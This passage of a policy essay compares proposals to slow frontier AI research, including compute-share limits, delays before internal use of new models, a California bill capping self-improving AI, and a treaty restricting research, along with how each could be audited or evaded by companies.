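But a limit on the share of compute doesn't limit the amount. If the company's total computing power grew 3.3-fold, a 20% share would give its researchers as many chip-hours as they had before the limit. The regulator would have to keep lowering the share to maintain the same limit on research.

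### A customer's request as a borderline case

Suppose a customer asks a coding assistant to repair a program, and the work takes ten chip-hours. Those hours initially count as serving a customer. If the company later trains a model on the exchange, or on another model's paraphrase of it, they count as capabilities compute instead.

Suppose that engineers read thousands of these exchanges, notice that the model often misuses a programming tool, and write training examples to correct it. None of the customers' text enters the training data, but their requests still help improve the next model. Under a literal reading of "any positive effect", the original ten hours would count as capabilities compute. But companies constantly learn from their customers, so this reading would put much of their ordinary business under the limit.

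A more sensible rule would count the engineers' new examples and the training that uses them, but leave the original requests under customer service, since customers would have made them anyway. The auditor would still need to watch for fake customers, such as a contractor who asks a model thousands of questions to generate training data.

The company may also decide to train on an exchange months after publishing its figures for that period. It would then have to correct the figures, or the published share would be too low.

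Dean and Larsen admit that a precise definition is difficult. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use supposedly harmless research to improve its models substantially. The ways of cheating that worry them most include misclassifying projects and running computations on somebody else's chips.

### Other ways to slow the American frontier

Dean and Larsen also helped to write Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project. This earlier piece suggests four ways for the US government to slow the most advanced developers:

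- **A temporary pause.** Companies could, for example, have to use all their compute to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares.** At least 70% of compute might go to customers and 25% to safety research that the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else.
- **Older models for research.** A company could automate its AI research only with models that had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
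- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a maximum.

Lifland and colleagues would start with the pause because it is the simplest to enforce, then choose either minimum shares or older models. They consider a risk limit the best policy in principle but the hardest to run well. Their example is a limit of less than 1% existential risk per month. Few people outside the field would regard this as strict, since a risk of just under 1% every month adds up to about 11% over a year.

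The rule about older models could have a large effect. If the time horizons METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, a nine-month delay would leave the company's automated researchers with a time horizon less than a fifth as long as its newest model's. The company would know which models it could use because it knows when it finished training each one, but the law would need to specify whether later fine-tuning restarts the delay.

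felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, also prefers limits on research compute to a pause. The reasoning is that a pause doesn't give people the most time at the capability levels where they need it.

### California's proposed cap on self-improving AI

California's November report recommends a power to cap "recursive self-improvement". The governor describes this as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". That phrase would be a bad basis for a law, because a company could have one engineer approve each design and argue that a person had been involved, even if AI agents had done nearly all the work.

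The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, would limit the share of compute that companies devote to such work. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. They would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute, and independent evaluators would check the reports. The bill thus combines Dean and Larsen's accounting with a delay similar to Lifland and colleagues'.

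The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter, compared with every year for SB 53's compute threshold. But the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. These conditions would protect companies from arbitrary limits but might make it hard to respond quickly.

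Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them. This is a reasonable way to exclude small companies and universities. But a lab in sixth place could be exempt while doing almost the same research, and somebody would have to decide how to measure speed. Public test scores would be a poor guide if a lab kept its best models inside the company.

Other politicians want to ban self-improving AI outright. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that a package introduced the same day would establish a temporary moratorium on it. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill in Congress to ban it until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. A ban makes the definition of self-improving AI even more important, because an engineer who misjudges it could commit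 a crime.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

The definition of capabilities research is also a problem for people who want more safety research, because the same work can advance both. Suppose a team trains a coding model to report when its program doesn't work. This improves safety because users are less likely to rely on faulty code, but it may also make the model a better programmer, because it can find and fix its mistakes.

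Dean and Larsen would count this project as capabilities work. Their rule makes cheating harder, since a company can't escape the limit by giving a project a safety-related purpose. But this project would have to compete for the same limited compute as work that does nothing for safety, so a company might drop it.

Lifland and colleagues would let the company count the project towards its safety share if it published all the code and outputs, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then check whether the company had published the work and wouldn't need to decide whether it was really about safety. A company would have little reason to pass off capabilities research as safety research, because its competitors could copy the results.

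This is a clever solution to the classification problem, but it could make compute thresholds go out of date faster. If a company's project discovered a much cheaper way to train models, the company would have to publish the method, making it available to everyone, including developers that no regulator supervises. Scher and colleagues also want to slow the development of dangerous AI, but they would make it illegal to share the same finding. The exceptions to the publication rule would need to cover such results, and somebody would have to identify them.

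### Open science and commercial secrets

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Under their treaty, a lecturer could break the law by teaching a prohibited method, and independent researchers couldn't openly check each other's work on it. The treaty would let researchers ask the international body whether a project is allowed, but many would probably avoid any project close to the prohibited areas.

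The treaty proposal cites American law on nuclear secrets, which treats some information about atomic weapons as restricted from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works outside government. The proposal acknowledges that it is unresolved whether this rule is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide the question. A ban on machine learning papers would face at least as much legal resistance, since the First Amendment probably protects algorithms.

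The proposals of Dean and Larsen, Lifland and colleagues, and Becker largely avoid this objection because they restrict what a few large companies do with their chips. A university group could still discover a better training method and publish it. This protects open science, but the large companies could use the published method too. That gap may be tolerable for now, because most of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue came from companies, and a company that adopted a new method would still have to use some of its limited research compute to test it on large models.

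Leading companies also already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so limits on their research would take less from open science than they would have in 2017. The evidence for this secrecy is mostly indirect, since outsiders can't count methods they have never seen:

- Scher and colleagues could find confident compute estimates for only some of the notable models they wanted to compare.
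- Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment covered material that could help other developers.
- California's earlier expert report found widespread opacity about how companies acquire data and test models before release, according to The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*.

Companies don't disclose comparable information about their staff. To estimate how many people work on frontier models, Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708. The researchers raised their estimate to about 5,000 because Anthropic and xAI hadn't published enough detail to be included.

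A publication ban would affect Meta and DeepSeek, whose detailed reports Barnett relied on, much more than a company that publishes little.

Commercial secrecy is a poor substitute for limits on research. A company that hides a method can still use it to build a more capable model, and employees may take it with them when they change jobs.

### Monitoring researchers or auditing companies

The treaty would need intrusive enforcement. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, governments could monitor where former AI researchers work, and auditors could work inside organisations likely to do prohibited research. Governments would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

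Scher and colleagues argue that restricting research is feasible because relatively few people can advance frontier AI. They estimate that the top companies have 5,000 technical staff, and they think only hundreds of people are critical to the work. But about 70,000 people attend leading AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people exploring a new approach on ordinary computers would be difficult to detect. This is a serious weakness, because the possibility of a new approach that needs little computing power is one of their main reasons for restricting research.

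They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that superintelligence could give one to ten people unprecedented power, which they consider a greater threat to freedom. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon without a treaty. Otherwise, people would give up some of their freedom to prevent a danger that might never have come.

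Auditing a few AI companies is much less intrusive than enforcing limits on research, because auditors wouldn't have to question academics about what they were working on. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Auditors of AI companies would need strict confidentiality rules, since they would see research plans and some customer data.

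The measurements would still be imprecise. If the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect from strong auditing means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 20% limit could secretly use up to 26% for capabilities research, nearly a third more than the law allowed.

Foreign competition is harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Lifland and colleagues reply that limits on American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. This is plausible as long as Chinese developers depend on American advances. If they make most of the important discoveries themselves, American limits will do much less to slow them, and only an international agreement could cover both countries.
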